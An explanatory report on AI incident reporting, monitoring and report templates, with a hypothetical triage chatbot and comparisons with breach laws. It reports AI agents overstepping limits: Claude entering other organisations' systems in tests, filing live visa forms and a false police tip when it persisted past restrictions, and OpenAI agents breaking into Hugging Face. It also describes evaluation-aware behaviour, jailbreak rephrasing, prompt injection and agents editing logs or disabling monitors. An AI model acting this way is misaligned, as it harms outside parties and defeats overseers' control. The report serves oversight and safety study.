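# AI incident reporting and post-deployment monitoring

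## What are AI incident reporting and post-deployment monitoring?

AI incident reporting is the practice of collecting accounts of events in which an AI system caused harm, or nearly did, so that the people who build, run and regulate AI systems can prevent similar events. Post-deployment monitoring is the ongoing collection and analysis of data on an AI system's behavior and effects once it is in use. Reporting depends on monitoring because someone has to notice an event before anyone can report it. Companies also need to report what they find through monitoring, since what a company learns from its own data protects only its own customers until it shares the information.

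In a hypothetical case, a company sells hospitals a chatbot that triages arriving patients by asking about their symptoms and ranking them by urgency. The chatbot underrates chest pain in older women. In March, at one hospital, it ranks a 74-year-old woman with a heart attack as non-urgent. A nurse from another ward happens to walk through the waiting room, notices that she is grey and sweating, and takes her straight to a doctor. She recovers fully. In May, the chatbot makes the same mistake at a second hospital. This time nobody happens to pass by, and the patient waits three hours and suffers permanent heart damage.

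The company is the provider, the organisation that develops an AI system or model and makes it available. The hospitals are deployers, meaning they use the system in their own work. A business that offers someone else's system to its own customers is also a deployer, and a firm that runs a public chatbot on its own model is both provider and deployer. The May event is an AI incident under any commonly used definition. The March event is a near miss because it caused no harm but foreseeably could have. Whether it also counts as an AI incident is disputed.

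### Does near harm count?

The AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, counts it. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property ..." in which an AI system played a part. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, draws the line at harm that occurred. In its definition, which Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, set out, the development, use or malfunction of an AI system must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

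- injury to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an "AI hazard", and Perset and Aranda count near misses as hazards. The March event is therefore an incident under the database's definition but a hazard under the OECD's.

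Aviation uses "accident" for events that cause substantial damage or loss of life, and "incident" for events that substantially raise the risk of an accident. The AI Incident Database uses "incident" for both harm and near harm. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) gives the example of a small cockpit fire, which is an "incident" if the crew put it out quickly and an "accident" if it burns them while they do so.

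Some of this is only a difference in vocabulary. The OECD's own monitor, which draws on news articles, tracks hazards as well as incidents. The choice of definition matters when a duty or a statistic depends on it. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to report a "serious incident", which Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, interpret as covering mainly realised harm and excluding near misses. The provider would then probably not have to report the March event, unless a lawyer could show that ranking women lower breached equality law. Severity thresholds can also exclude events that are not near misses. According to GovAI's brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026, and California officials said that the break-in fell below the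 state's threshold for mandatory reporting. GovAI is a think tank that wants reporting rules to include near misses.

The main argument for counting near misses is that they may far outnumber harmful incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a hospital study in which 82 per cent of reported safety incidents did no harm, 18 per cent did minor or temporary harm and under 1 per cent did major harm. A system that recorded only harm would have missed about four fifths of those incidents. Wei and Heim make their case conditional on AI failures following similar proportions, and nobody knows whether they do. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting AI near misses, so the data needed to find out do not exist.

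Including near harms risks a flood of reports, because almost any wrong answer from a chatbot could have hurt somebody. Wei and Heim warn that a threshold set too low will make the useful reports hard to find. A workable rule therefore has to define how close to harm an event must come. Atherton and McGregor require that something outside the system stopped the harm. It is a near harm if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. A transfer to a voice-cloning fraudster is also a near harm if a bank clerk interrupts it. A wrong answer on which nobody relied is an "issue", the database's term for a risk that has not yet become an event. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) introduced that category after such submissions had piled up in the review queue for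 two years.

The test gives an odd result in the triage case. The March event qualifies because the nurse who stepped in came from another ward. If the hospital had assigned her to check every ranking, she would arguably have been part of the system, since Atherton and McGregor count human operators and workflows as parts of it. The event would then have been excluded because a safeguard had worked as intended, even though the chatbot's fault was the same. Excluding such events may be a sensible way to keep a public archive manageable, but a hospital that used the test for its own log would lose the cases it could learn from with the least harm.

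US agencies have since chosen a looser test for a narrower class of event. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the federal standards, signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA), covers "super intelligence", the US government's term in late 2026 for advanced AI. It defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that break the limits set for it, without instructions to do so from its operator or an attacker. A control near-miss is an event that stopped short of this but presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of it. An agent stopped by a built-in block could still count as a near-miss, because the definition doesn't require outside intervention.

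### Why tests before release miss failures

Providers test their systems before release, but the tests don't catch every problem, so monitoring has to continue after deployment. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three workshops and 87 papers to explain why the tests miss problems. Most tests take place in controlled settings that lack the variety of real use. The same input can also produce different outputs, so a system that passes a test once may fail it the next time. Some models can also detect that they are being evaluated, and they may behave differently when they are not.

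Tests can miss a fault simply because it is rare. If a fault appears once in 100,000 conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it, while a product that handles a million conversations a day will show it about ten times daily. Exposure is the amount of use over which incidents are counted, measured in units such as conversations, patients or miles, and no test comes close to the exposure of a popular product.

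More testing of the same kind would not help with uses that the testers never imagined. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) gives the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users provoked into posting racist messages within a day of its release in 2016. Attackers also look for these gaps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how researchers got past a model's safety training just by rephrasing harmful requests, for instance in the past tense.

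AI systems and their uses also change after deployment. A provider updates the model, or a deployer connects it to new data or gives it to a different population. Users adapt too. Patients may learn which words get them seen sooner, and the chatbot then receives descriptions of chest pain unlike those in its tests. Engineers use the term "drift" for the gradual loss of fit between a system and its surroundings.

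Wei and Heim go further and invoke normal accident theory, which holds that severe accidents are inevitable over time in sufficiently complex systems. Monitoring can be justified without this claim, but it does not excuse weak testing. The provider could have found the triage fault before release by giving the chatbot identical symptoms and varying only the patient's age and sex.

### The loop from detection to recurrence

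According to Wei and Heim, industries with long experience of reporting investigate and analyze incident reports, make changes, and then monitor whether the changes worked. They judge that AI has not yet reached this stage. The full loop has six steps: detect, report, investigate, fix, share and check for recurrence.

**Detect.** *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) sorts the information used in monitoring into three kinds: where and how much a model is used, how people use the applications built on it, and what impacts and incidents follow. This information is rarely held in one place. In health care, *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) assigns developers to track drift and stability and adopting organisations to check clinical safety, and it warns that separate data stores may limit monitoring across organisations. In the triage case, the provider's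 logs might hold the conversation and the ranking, but only the hospital knows that the patient was having a heart attack. Automated monitors also miss problems that people catch. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents.

**Report.** The nurse tells the hospital's safety office, which tells the AI system's provider and, where the law requires it, an authority. Many near misses are never reported because the patient is unharmed and staff are busy.

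To investigate, the provider's engineers retrieve the conversation and the model version that was running that day. They replay the conversation with the patient's age and sex changed and find that the ranking rises when the patient is a 40-year-old man, which shows that the case is part of a pattern.

**Fix.** The first hospital can act within hours by sending everyone with chest pain to a nurse, whatever the chatbot's ranking. The provider needs longer to correct the chatbot. Wei and Heim point out that the safety failures of AI models are probabilistic and harder to remove from the model itself than security flaws, which engineers can patch. A correction may only make the error rarer.

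**Share.** The provider warns every other hospital that uses the chatbot. A regulator or a public database can also get the warning to hospitals that use other companies' chatbots, which may have the same weakness.

**Check for recurrence.** The provider and the hospitals compare the chatbot's rankings of older women with their eventual diagnoses, and do so again after each update. If they find a similar event, the AI Incident Database's term for it is "variant", meaning a distinct incident with the same system and much the same causes and harm.

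Of these steps, sharing the report would have been the most certain to prevent the injury in May. A one-line warning in April, advising staff at the second hospital to assess chest pain by hand, would have been enough, even if nobody there knew why the chatbot failed. A corrected model would also have protected the patient, but only if the engineers had found the right cause and released the new version within two months. The check for recurrence comes too late for her but protects the next patient. All of these steps depend on the nurse reporting an event that harmed nobody. If only harmful events had counted as incidents, the March event might never have been reported outside the first hospital, and the May injury would have been the first entry in the record.

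Organisations need not take the steps strictly in order. NIST, NSA and CISA divide the work into five stages (prepare, detect, respond, recover and report), with preparation starting before any incident, but they intend companies to consult all five throughout. For severe incidents, Wei and Heim suggest sending a short notice soon after discovery and the findings later, which would allow a warning to go out during the investigation.

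### From aviation to AI

AI incident reporting is modeled on aviation, where US workers have sent more than two million reports to a confidential system since 1975. Deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, which McGregor attributes partly to the industry's habit of studying its own failures. In medicine, US hospitals must report severe incidents to state agencies, and makers of medical devices must report malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration. AI had no comparable system when McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018. The database's founding paper, two years later, described an archive of more than 1,000 reports, many of them about the same events, and argued that companies kept repeating one another's mistakes because they had no shared record of them. McGregor (2026) acknowledges in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that the wider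 exchange of incident data between companies and governments has still not happened.

Governments took up incident reporting later. Wei and Heim found that by July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. California followed that year with a law that requires frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, to report a few kinds of "critical safety incident", and New York adopted the same term in 2026. The federal government acted in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website when the practice form failed to load. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), a White House task force then declared that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and within days NIST,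 NSA and CISA issued their guidance, which remains voluntary.

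## What would an AI incident report contain?

Most readers of an incident report did not witness the incident. Engineers need enough detail to find the right system and logs, regulators need to judge how urgent the incident is, and other organisations need to work out whether they have the same problem. No standard form exists. Sidhu and colleagues compared the leading proposals and found that all cover dates, systems, causes and harms but differ a good deal in how much detail they require.

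### The fields and what each is for

A report on the triage chatbot would start by identifying who is filing it. The template that Sidhu and colleagues propose has boxes for developer, deployer, user and third party. The filer's role matters because the hospital and the provider each hold only part of the evidence, and an investigator can use the contact details to gather the rest.

Dates let engineers compare the event with the system's update history. If the chatbot began to underrate chest pain in the week of a new release, they would look at that release first. The European Commission's form separates the start of an incident, its end and its detection, but the Commission has not formally defined these terms. The end could be the day the provider fixed the system or the day the harm stopped, which would never come for a patient with permanent heart damage.

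The system field has to include the version because a provider can replace the model behind a product without renaming the product. Without the version, engineers could not replay the March conversation faithfully.

The deployment setting covers what the system was for, how people actually used it, what other software it could access and how much it could do without approval. The same fault is more dangerous in a hospital where the chatbot's ranking alone decides the order in which patients are seen than in one where a nurse confirms every ranking.

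The event description should include only what someone could observe. "The chatbot ranked a 74-year-old woman with chest pain as non-urgent" is an observation, whereas "the chatbot is biased against women" is a theory about the cause. Sidhu and colleagues tell reporters to keep causal explanations out of this field because a wrong early guess can mislead later readers.

Reporters enter their theories in a field for suspected causes. The template lists data, model, system, deployment context, user behavior, organisational context, governance gaps and external factors, and reporters can tick as many as apply, or "unknown". Several often apply. For example, the chatbot's training data may have contained too few cases of older women with heart attacks, and the hospital may also have removed the nurse who used to check the queue.

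The harm fields cover who was harmed, the type of harm, its severity and the number of people affected. They should include people who never used the system, such as a pedestrian hit by a driverless car. Severity can be hard to record because a reporter may not know for months whether a patient will recover.

A field for the response so far shows whether anyone is still at risk and whether the system may have changed since the incident. Under the EU AI Act, a provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. Sidhu and colleagues' template has no separate field for the response.

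Finally, reporters should show how sure they are. The template has them mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown. Without those labels, a blank box for the number of people harmed could mean that nobody was harmed or that nobody has counted.

### Six frameworks compared

The frameworks differ partly because they serve different purposes. The OECD published its 29 criteria in 2025 as a common benchmark for countries and industries. The same year, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) set out components for a mandatory reporting regime, which it also meant to guide voluntary and citizen reports. The European Commission has two templates for reports under the AI Act, one for high-risk systems and one for general-purpose models with systemic risk. California's law on frontier developers, SB 53, requires at least four items: the date, the reasons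 the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short, plain statement of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of a frontier model.

*Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting* (2026) is a specification from ETSI, a European standards body. Its first part, TS 104 158-1, defines a record that describes where incident information can be found. The record has seven fields, five of them compulsory, which include the type of resource, its name, its address and whom to contact. The fields for an incident itself are in the second part, which follows the OECD's structure.

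| Framework | System and setting | Cause | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 29 criteria (2025) | Context of use, autonomy, whether several systems interacted | Direct cause or contributing factor; categories such as overreliance, misuse and human error; failures in data, model or system | Many kinds of affected group, including children, trade unions and businesses |
| CSET, components for mandatory reports (2025) | Technical documents such as system cards, model cards and datasheets | Detailed categories from the start | Type and severity, plus whether the harm can be remedied, whether people had a choice, and how often it occurs |
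| European Commission, two templates (2025) | EU database number, serial or batch number, software and firmware versions | What went wrong and the likely cause; definitive root cause in the final report | Mainly harm to users |
| California, four items (SB 53) | Whether the event involved internal use of a frontier model | No separate item | No separate item, though the reasons for reporting may cover it |
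| ETSI TS 104 158-1 (March 2026) | None: the record describes where incident information is kept | None | None |
| Sidhu and colleagues, template (July 2026) | Model name, version and intended use; actual use, configuration and safeguards where known | Suspected factors, with "unknown" as an option | Affected parties, harm types, and numbers of users and non-users |

Some of these choices fit some systems poorly. A batch number identifies a faulty medical device, but a chatbot that runs on its provider's servers has no batch. The focus on users would also miss much of the harm from AI agents, which can send emails or submit forms to people who have never heard of the system.

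ETSI's specification describes three communities with different needs: governments, companies that sell AI, and outside collectors of incidents. Each can keep its own format and list it in a shared directory, modelled on a decentralised register of software vulnerabilities. This avoids years of negotiation over a single format, but it only makes reports easier to find. Researchers who want to count how often a fault occurs still need reports that record the same information in the same way.

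### Should a report explain the incident or only raise the alarm?

The frameworks differ most in what a report is for. It could contain enough information to work out the cause, or only enough for an authority to decide whether to open an inquiry. The OECD and CSET lean towards the fuller kind, with detailed causal categories from the outset, while California's four items amount to an alert. Sidhu and colleagues see this as a lack of consensus about purpose and add another possible purpose, finding patterns across many incidents, such as whether models without a certain safeguard are involved in harmful events unusually often.

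Causal detail is worth collecting early because memories fade and companies delete logs. An authority with a small staff may never investigate most of the cases it receives, so the original report may be the only account. Detailed categories also let analysts compare large numbers of reports without first having to read a short narrative for each one.

One objection to detailed forms is that the person filing the report often does not know the cause. A hospital cannot inspect the chatbot's training data, so if the form requires a cause, its safety office has to guess or leave the box empty. Anyone who later counts the database entries could mistake that guess for a finding. Long forms also take time to complete, which delays the warning to other hospitals. Even CSET recommends an independent agency, as well as a detailed form, to uncover facts that reporters cannot see when they file.

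Staged reports, which Wei and Heim also favour for severe incidents, are a compromise between speed and completeness. Under Sidhu and colleagues' proposal, the reporter first sends what it can reasonably know: the system, how people were using it, the main types of harm, a rough estimate of their size and any suspected causes. The receiving body assigns a case number, which the reporter uses in follow-up and final reports as more facts emerge. The AI Act similarly allows a provider to submit an incomplete initial report to meet the deadline and a complete one afterwards.

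Anthropic's disclosures about its Claude models show the benefits and drawbacks of reporting in stages. On 30 July 2026 the company described three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts, which are records of the model's sessions. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company wanted to disclose quickly, so it relied on an AI agent for the search, which missed a set of transcripts. In August, staff found the missing set, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, found no further cases as serious, and published the fuller account on 9 September. Disclosing before the search was complete let the public learn of the first three incidents about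 six weeks earlier, but it also made the first count wrong. A staged form with a confidence label would have let Anthropic report that it had found three incidents so far and describe how it had searched.

Staged reporting doesn't settle how much the first report should say about causes. Sidhu and colleagues worry that open-ended questions with little guidance will produce uninformative answers unless a formal investigation follows. A follow-up can also fail because the evidence is gone by the time anyone looks for it. The initial report could reduce that risk by stating which logs and which version of the model the company has preserved. This would add one line, take little effort, and not require the reporter to have a theory of the cause.

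### What agents add

For the triage chatbot, one conversation and the ranking it produced may be enough to reproduce the fault. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, with little human direction. Its mistake may begin forty steps before the harmful action, with a web page it read or a tool that returned an error.

An investigator therefore needs a record of the whole sequence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), as described by Sidhu and colleagues, sorts the possible causes of an incident into three groups. System factors include the agent's training data. Contextual factors include the tools the agent could use and malicious instructions hidden in a document. Processing errors include misreading a request. The paper also specifies the activity logs and system information an investigator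 needs to tell these causes apart.

Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts to list 17 kinds of information for reports on agents that attackers have compromised. They suggest that the description of the agent may also suit cases without an attacker. The list includes:

- the messages between agent and user, and the text the model generated while reasoning
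- the data the agent read or changed, and where that data came from
- the tools it could use, and the tools it did use, with the exact inputs and responses
- whose identity and permissions it acted under, and who first gave it the task
- for systems of several agents, which agents took part and what they sent one another

Several entries come in pairs, one for what the design allowed or intended and one for what happened. An agent may have permission to use ten tools but use only two. Its designers may have intended a person to approve every purchase, but the user switched approvals off. A report that recorded only the design would not show that approvals were off, which could be the most important fact about the incident.

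The context is the part of the record most easily lost. It includes everything the model could process at a given moment, such as the prompt, retrieved documents and earlier tool results. A malicious instruction on a web page may enter the context, change what the agent does and then disappear when the page changes. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore want companies to store the full context in a form that nobody, including the agent, can alter unnoticed, since a compromised agent could edit its own logs.

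Even a complete log can be hard to use. A browsing agent's log may record a click at a certain position on the screen, and an investigator cannot tell from this whether the agent scrolled down a page or pressed "approve". Someone has to translate such events into actions a reader can understand, and Pustozerova and colleagues consider this an unsolved problem.

A company should not send all of this material to a regulator in its first report, because it may contain customers' personal data, passwords and trade secrets. An attacker might also provoke an incident to force their disclosure. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish the evidence a company keeps from the information it discloses, and suggest different levels of detail for public reports, attempts to reproduce the incident and court cases. This distinction suits staged reporting, because a company can store a lot of evidence on the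 day of the incident and still send only a one-page notice.

### A report on the visa applications

The visa applications that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 are a useful test of the fields. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unwanted behavior by Claude, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. The company did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Press reports supplied some of the missing details. Cross's *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (2026) identifies the State Department and the failed practice environments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives the number of applications in each month.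 Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) and ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) cover the company's response.

A member of the public could have written the initial report below from these accounts. It combines Sidhu and colleagues' template with fields for notification, response and the agent's activity.

| Field | Entry | Confidence |
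|---|---|---|
| Report type | Initial | Known |
| Reporter | Third party with no link to Anthropic or the State Department | Known |
| Date of occurrence | One application in May 2026 and 19 in August 2026 | Known |
| Date of detection | After the August filings and by early October 2026, in a review of transcripts | Estimated |
| Date of notification | US officials in early October 2026; the public on 9 October | Known, except for the exact day officials heard |
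| End date | When Anthropic restricted live web access in its evaluations, by 11 October 2026 | Estimated |
| System and version | A Claude model; exact version to follow | Version unknown |
| Deployment setting | An internal evaluation in which the model could reach the live web | Known |
| Intended task | Work on a visa form in a practice environment, without submitting a real application | Estimated |
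| What happened | The model submitted 20 incomplete applications for nonimmigrant visas through the State Department's public website | Known |
| Suspected cause | The practice environment failed to load, the live site was within reach, and the model carried on instead of stopping | Estimated |
| Contributing factors | Model issue, system issue, deployment context | Estimated |
| Affected parties | The State Department; whether the forms contained real people's details is to follow | Partly unknown |
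| Harm | No serious effect reported; all 20 applications were still unprocessed when reviewers found them | Known |
| Response so far | Less live web access in evaluations, more oversight, changes to training, notice to the White House and the agency | Known in outline |
| Agent record | Prompt, tools, permissions, action log and any human approval step to follow from Anthropic | Unknown |

The outsider can fill in the dates and consequences fairly well. The missing entries are mostly in the agent record, and they are the ones that would explain the event. If the model was prompted to stop before submitting, the main fault lies in how it followed instructions. If it was prompted only to complete the form, the test's designers bear more of the blame. The log would also show whether the model had any sign that it had left the practice environment.

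The suspected cause needs careful treatment. According to ABC News, Anthropic attributes most of the behaviors it disclosed to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. That fits the visa case, but persistence is a pattern of behavior, and an investigator would still need to find out what in the training produced it.

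Accounts of the response also differ. Southern reports that Anthropic cut live web access for internal evaluations, while EconoTimes describes a narrower change, with some live capabilities switched off and access reduced. The difference affects whether the same thing could happen again, so a final report would have to state exactly which evaluations can still reach the open web.

The case doesn't fit neatly into Sidhu and colleagues' categories. Their list of intended uses runs from facial recognition to content generation but has no entry for agents, so the reporter would have to tick "other". Reporters must also choose at least one type of harm, but the list has no option for "none". Both omissions would be easy to fix, but the missing "none" matters more because it makes near misses harder to file.

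The 20 applications on the form could also count as one incident, as two (May and August) or as 20, and Sidhu and colleagues list this ambiguity among the field's open problems. One report with two dates is probably best for learning from what happened, since the applications appear to share a cause. But the choice can change the total in incident statistics by up to a factor of 20, so a database should record the number of events separately from the number of reports.

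California's four items would produce a much shorter document. The dates would be May and August 2026, the plain statement would fit in a sentence, and the answer on internal use would probably be yes. The reporter would have trouble explaining why the event qualifies, because nobody died or was injured and no catastrophe followed. Even if the event qualified, the form would not require the reporter to mention that the practice environment failed to load, which is the detail most useful to another company running similar tests.

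### Why one date is not enough

Anthropic's disclosure also covered a false tip to the police in Philadelphia. ABC News reports that the company had asked its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July 2026 the model landed on a police site about unsolved murders and filled in a form saying it might have information about one of the cases. The police didn't know about this until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found the submission in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to officers.

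The date of detection is less certain. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026), citing the news site TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months after the model sent it. Detection therefore came after 18 September, most likely late in the month, so a careful reporter would enter "late September" and tick "estimated".

Eighty-one days passed between the model's tip to the police and Anthropic's call to them. At least 62 of those days passed before Anthropic knew about the tip, and at most 19 passed after. A company that is slow to notice such a tip needs better monitoring, while one that notices at once but is slow to tell the police needs a stricter disclosure rule, or perhaps a regulator. An outsider who knew only the dates of the tip and the call could not tell whether Anthropic had been slow to notice or slow to disclose.

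A form with a single date box would force the reporter to omit either when the event happened or when the company found out. Entering only 7 October, when the company found out, would make an old event look new, and engineers would compare it with the wrong version of the model. If the reporter entered only 18 July, when the event happened, an authority couldn't check a legal deadline that runs from when the company became aware.

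Sidhu and colleagues' template has fields for the dates an incident started, was detected and ended, and the receiving body's system adds the date each report was submitted. None of these dates shows when the people affected heard about the incident, which may be before or after the authority did, or never. In Philadelphia the affected party was a police force that could act on the information, so reports should have a separate field for the date the affected party heard.

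The dates matter in the visa case too. If reviewers found all the applications together after August, as EconoTimes' account suggests, then the one from May went unnoticed for around three months while the model submitted 19 more. If somebody had spotted it in May, the August filings would reflect a failure to act on a known problem, which is much more serious. A form that gave only "May to August 2026" would not show which of these happened.

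In both the visa applications and the false tip, a model submitted a form to a live government site during a test, but the suspected causes differ. A more reliable practice environment might have prevented the visa applications, but not the false tip in Philadelphia, where the test itself sent the model to random live pages. Blocking live submissions would have prevented both. An engineer can see this only if the reports record the setting and the suspected cause as well as the outcome.

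Long gaps before detection can also reduce the evidence left to report. Anthropic found the fourth incident in its cybersecurity tests in August 2026, about seven months after it happened in January. The AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this minimum may run out before anyone recognises a slow-moving attack. A company that deleted its records at six months could not have found the January incident by searching them in August.

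## How does it differ from reporting a cybersecurity breach?

A cybersecurity breach compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system. Organisations have reported breaches to authorities for years, so breach rules are an obvious model for AI incident reporting. The two kinds of event overlap, but NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) distinguishes a control incident by its source, which is an AI system, and a cybersecurity incident by its target, which is the system or information at risk.

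### Source and target

In a control incident, one or more AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". These must be limits the operator set to define the agent's task or keep it under human oversight. The incident can happen during development, testing or use, and it counts even if nobody outside the company notices any effect. An event that only creates a risk of such actions is a control near-miss.

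The definition of a cybersecurity incident is older and comes from federal law. It covers any event that, without lawful authority, "actually or imminently jeopardizes" the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system. It also covers actual or imminent violations of law, security policies or acceptable-use policies.

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI system will read, such as an email or a web page. The agencies call an action uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. If an agent reads such an email and sends the attacker a customer list, they therefore treat the action as instructed, even though the operator never asked for it. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. When an agent obeys a hidden instruction, the company needs to keep attackers' text away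 from it or limit what it can do after reading such text. Keeping attackers out would not help if nobody directed the action, so engineers have to look at the model's training and the limits around it.

The distinction can be hard to apply. An investigator has to know what the agent read. If the malicious page has since changed and the company kept no copy, a prompt injection can look just like a control incident. Some events will also be mixed. An attacker might tell an agent to copy a file, and the agent might switch off a monitor to get it without being told to. The agencies say only that injected actions are not the "primary cause" of a control incident, so a company would have to decide which part of the event mattered more.

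The table sorts four cases under the two federal definitions and the OECD's broader definition of an AI incident.

| Case | Cybersecurity incident? | Control incident? | AI incident (OECD)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker uses prompt injection to steal patient records through a hospital's AI agent | Yes: the records lose their confidentiality | No: the attacker instructed the agent | Yes: the theft violates the patients' privacy |
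| An agent files real forms on a government website unasked | Usually no, unless it breaks a law or an acceptable-use policy | Yes, if the action is significant and outside the task | Only if harm follows |
| An agent breaks into another company's systems unasked | Yes, for the company it enters | Yes | Yes, if the break-in causes harm |
| A chatbot gives harmful medical advice and a patient follows it | No | No | Yes |

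The 20 visa applications that Anthropic's model filed belong in the second row. Anyone can use the State Department's public form, so the model did not need to bypass any security to submit them. The agencies list unauthorised communications with outsiders and unauthorised financial transactions as examples of control incidents beyond cybersecurity.

The break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face meets both definitions, so each company has something to report. OpenAI can explain what its agents were supposed to do, and Hugging Face knows which systems they entered.

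The medical chatbot meets neither federal definition. A patient was harmed, but the chatbot stayed within its task, nobody attacked it and no information leaked. The triage chatbot also meets neither definition. The definition that covers exceeding an operator's limits concerns agents that take actions, so a wrong answer fits it poorly, though a lawyer might argue that a chatbot exceeds those limits if it gives medical advice after its operator has told it not to.

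US officials had considered a category that would include such cases. In *AI Incident Management*, a set of slides for a May 2026 workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed the term "AI-induced incidents" for harm from the use or failure of an AI system without a security compromise. Their examples include made-up answers and chatbots that encourage a user's delusions or self-harm. The October guidance is narrower because it is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. NIST has not dropped the wider subject. Its bulletin on the workshop's findings, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), covers harm from misuse and malfunction as well as attacks.

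### What breach laws require

Three laws show how breach reporting works. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. NIS2 is an EU directive on the cybersecurity of important services such as energy, transport and health care. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) is a US law whose reporting duties have not yet taken effect.

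| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | A personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours after the organisation becomes aware, where feasible | In force |
| NIS2 | An incident that causes or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report a month after that notice | In force through national laws |
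| CIRCIA | A qualifying cyber incident, or a ransom payment | 72 hours after a reasonable belief that the incident occurred; 24 hours after a payment | Final rule awaiting White House approval |

CIRCIA will apply to many owners and operators of critical infrastructure in 16 sectors, according to Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026). CISA sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, and it was still pending on 10 November (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. The law firm Wiley notes in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* that the government has not released the final text, so the details could still surprise companies.

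The EU may relax its rules on reporting personal data breaches. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that organisations report a breach to regulators only if it is likely to cause a high risk, and that they have 96 hours to do so instead of 72 (LexBlog, 2025). The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, backed the 96-hour limit in October 2026. Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) stresses that the 72-hour limit still applies, because the Council has only set out a negotiating position. Talks cannot start until the European Parliament agrees its own position.

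The Commission also wants to spare companies from reporting the same event several times. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus Regulations* describes the Commission's plan for a single EU entry point for reports under various data protection and cybersecurity laws. The Council would prefer an entry point in each country, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the Council also wants an EU-level information point alongside the national ones.

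### Compromise comes before harm

Suppose a thief copies the chatbot's conversation logs at the first hospital in the triage case, and the chatbot separately ranks a woman with a heart attack as non-urgent. The GDPR gives the hospital 72 hours to report the theft after learning of it. A risk to the patients is enough to require a report, even without evidence that anyone has misused the records. Before the hospital can report the chatbot's error, somebody has to connect the woman's injury with the ranking, which could take weeks if the staff assume that she arrived late.

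Breach laws capture many events that would count as near misses in AI incident reporting. NIS2 explicitly covers incidents that could cause severe disruption. Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, harm triggers the duty to report serious incidents and a compromise alone does not, as Pustozerova and colleagues point out. A provider that discovered a flaw allowing data theft through its agent would have nothing to report under that duty until the flaw led to harm. The Commission's high-risk threshold would narrow this gap by weakening the GDPR, because regulators would no longer hear about breaches that pose only a moderate risk.

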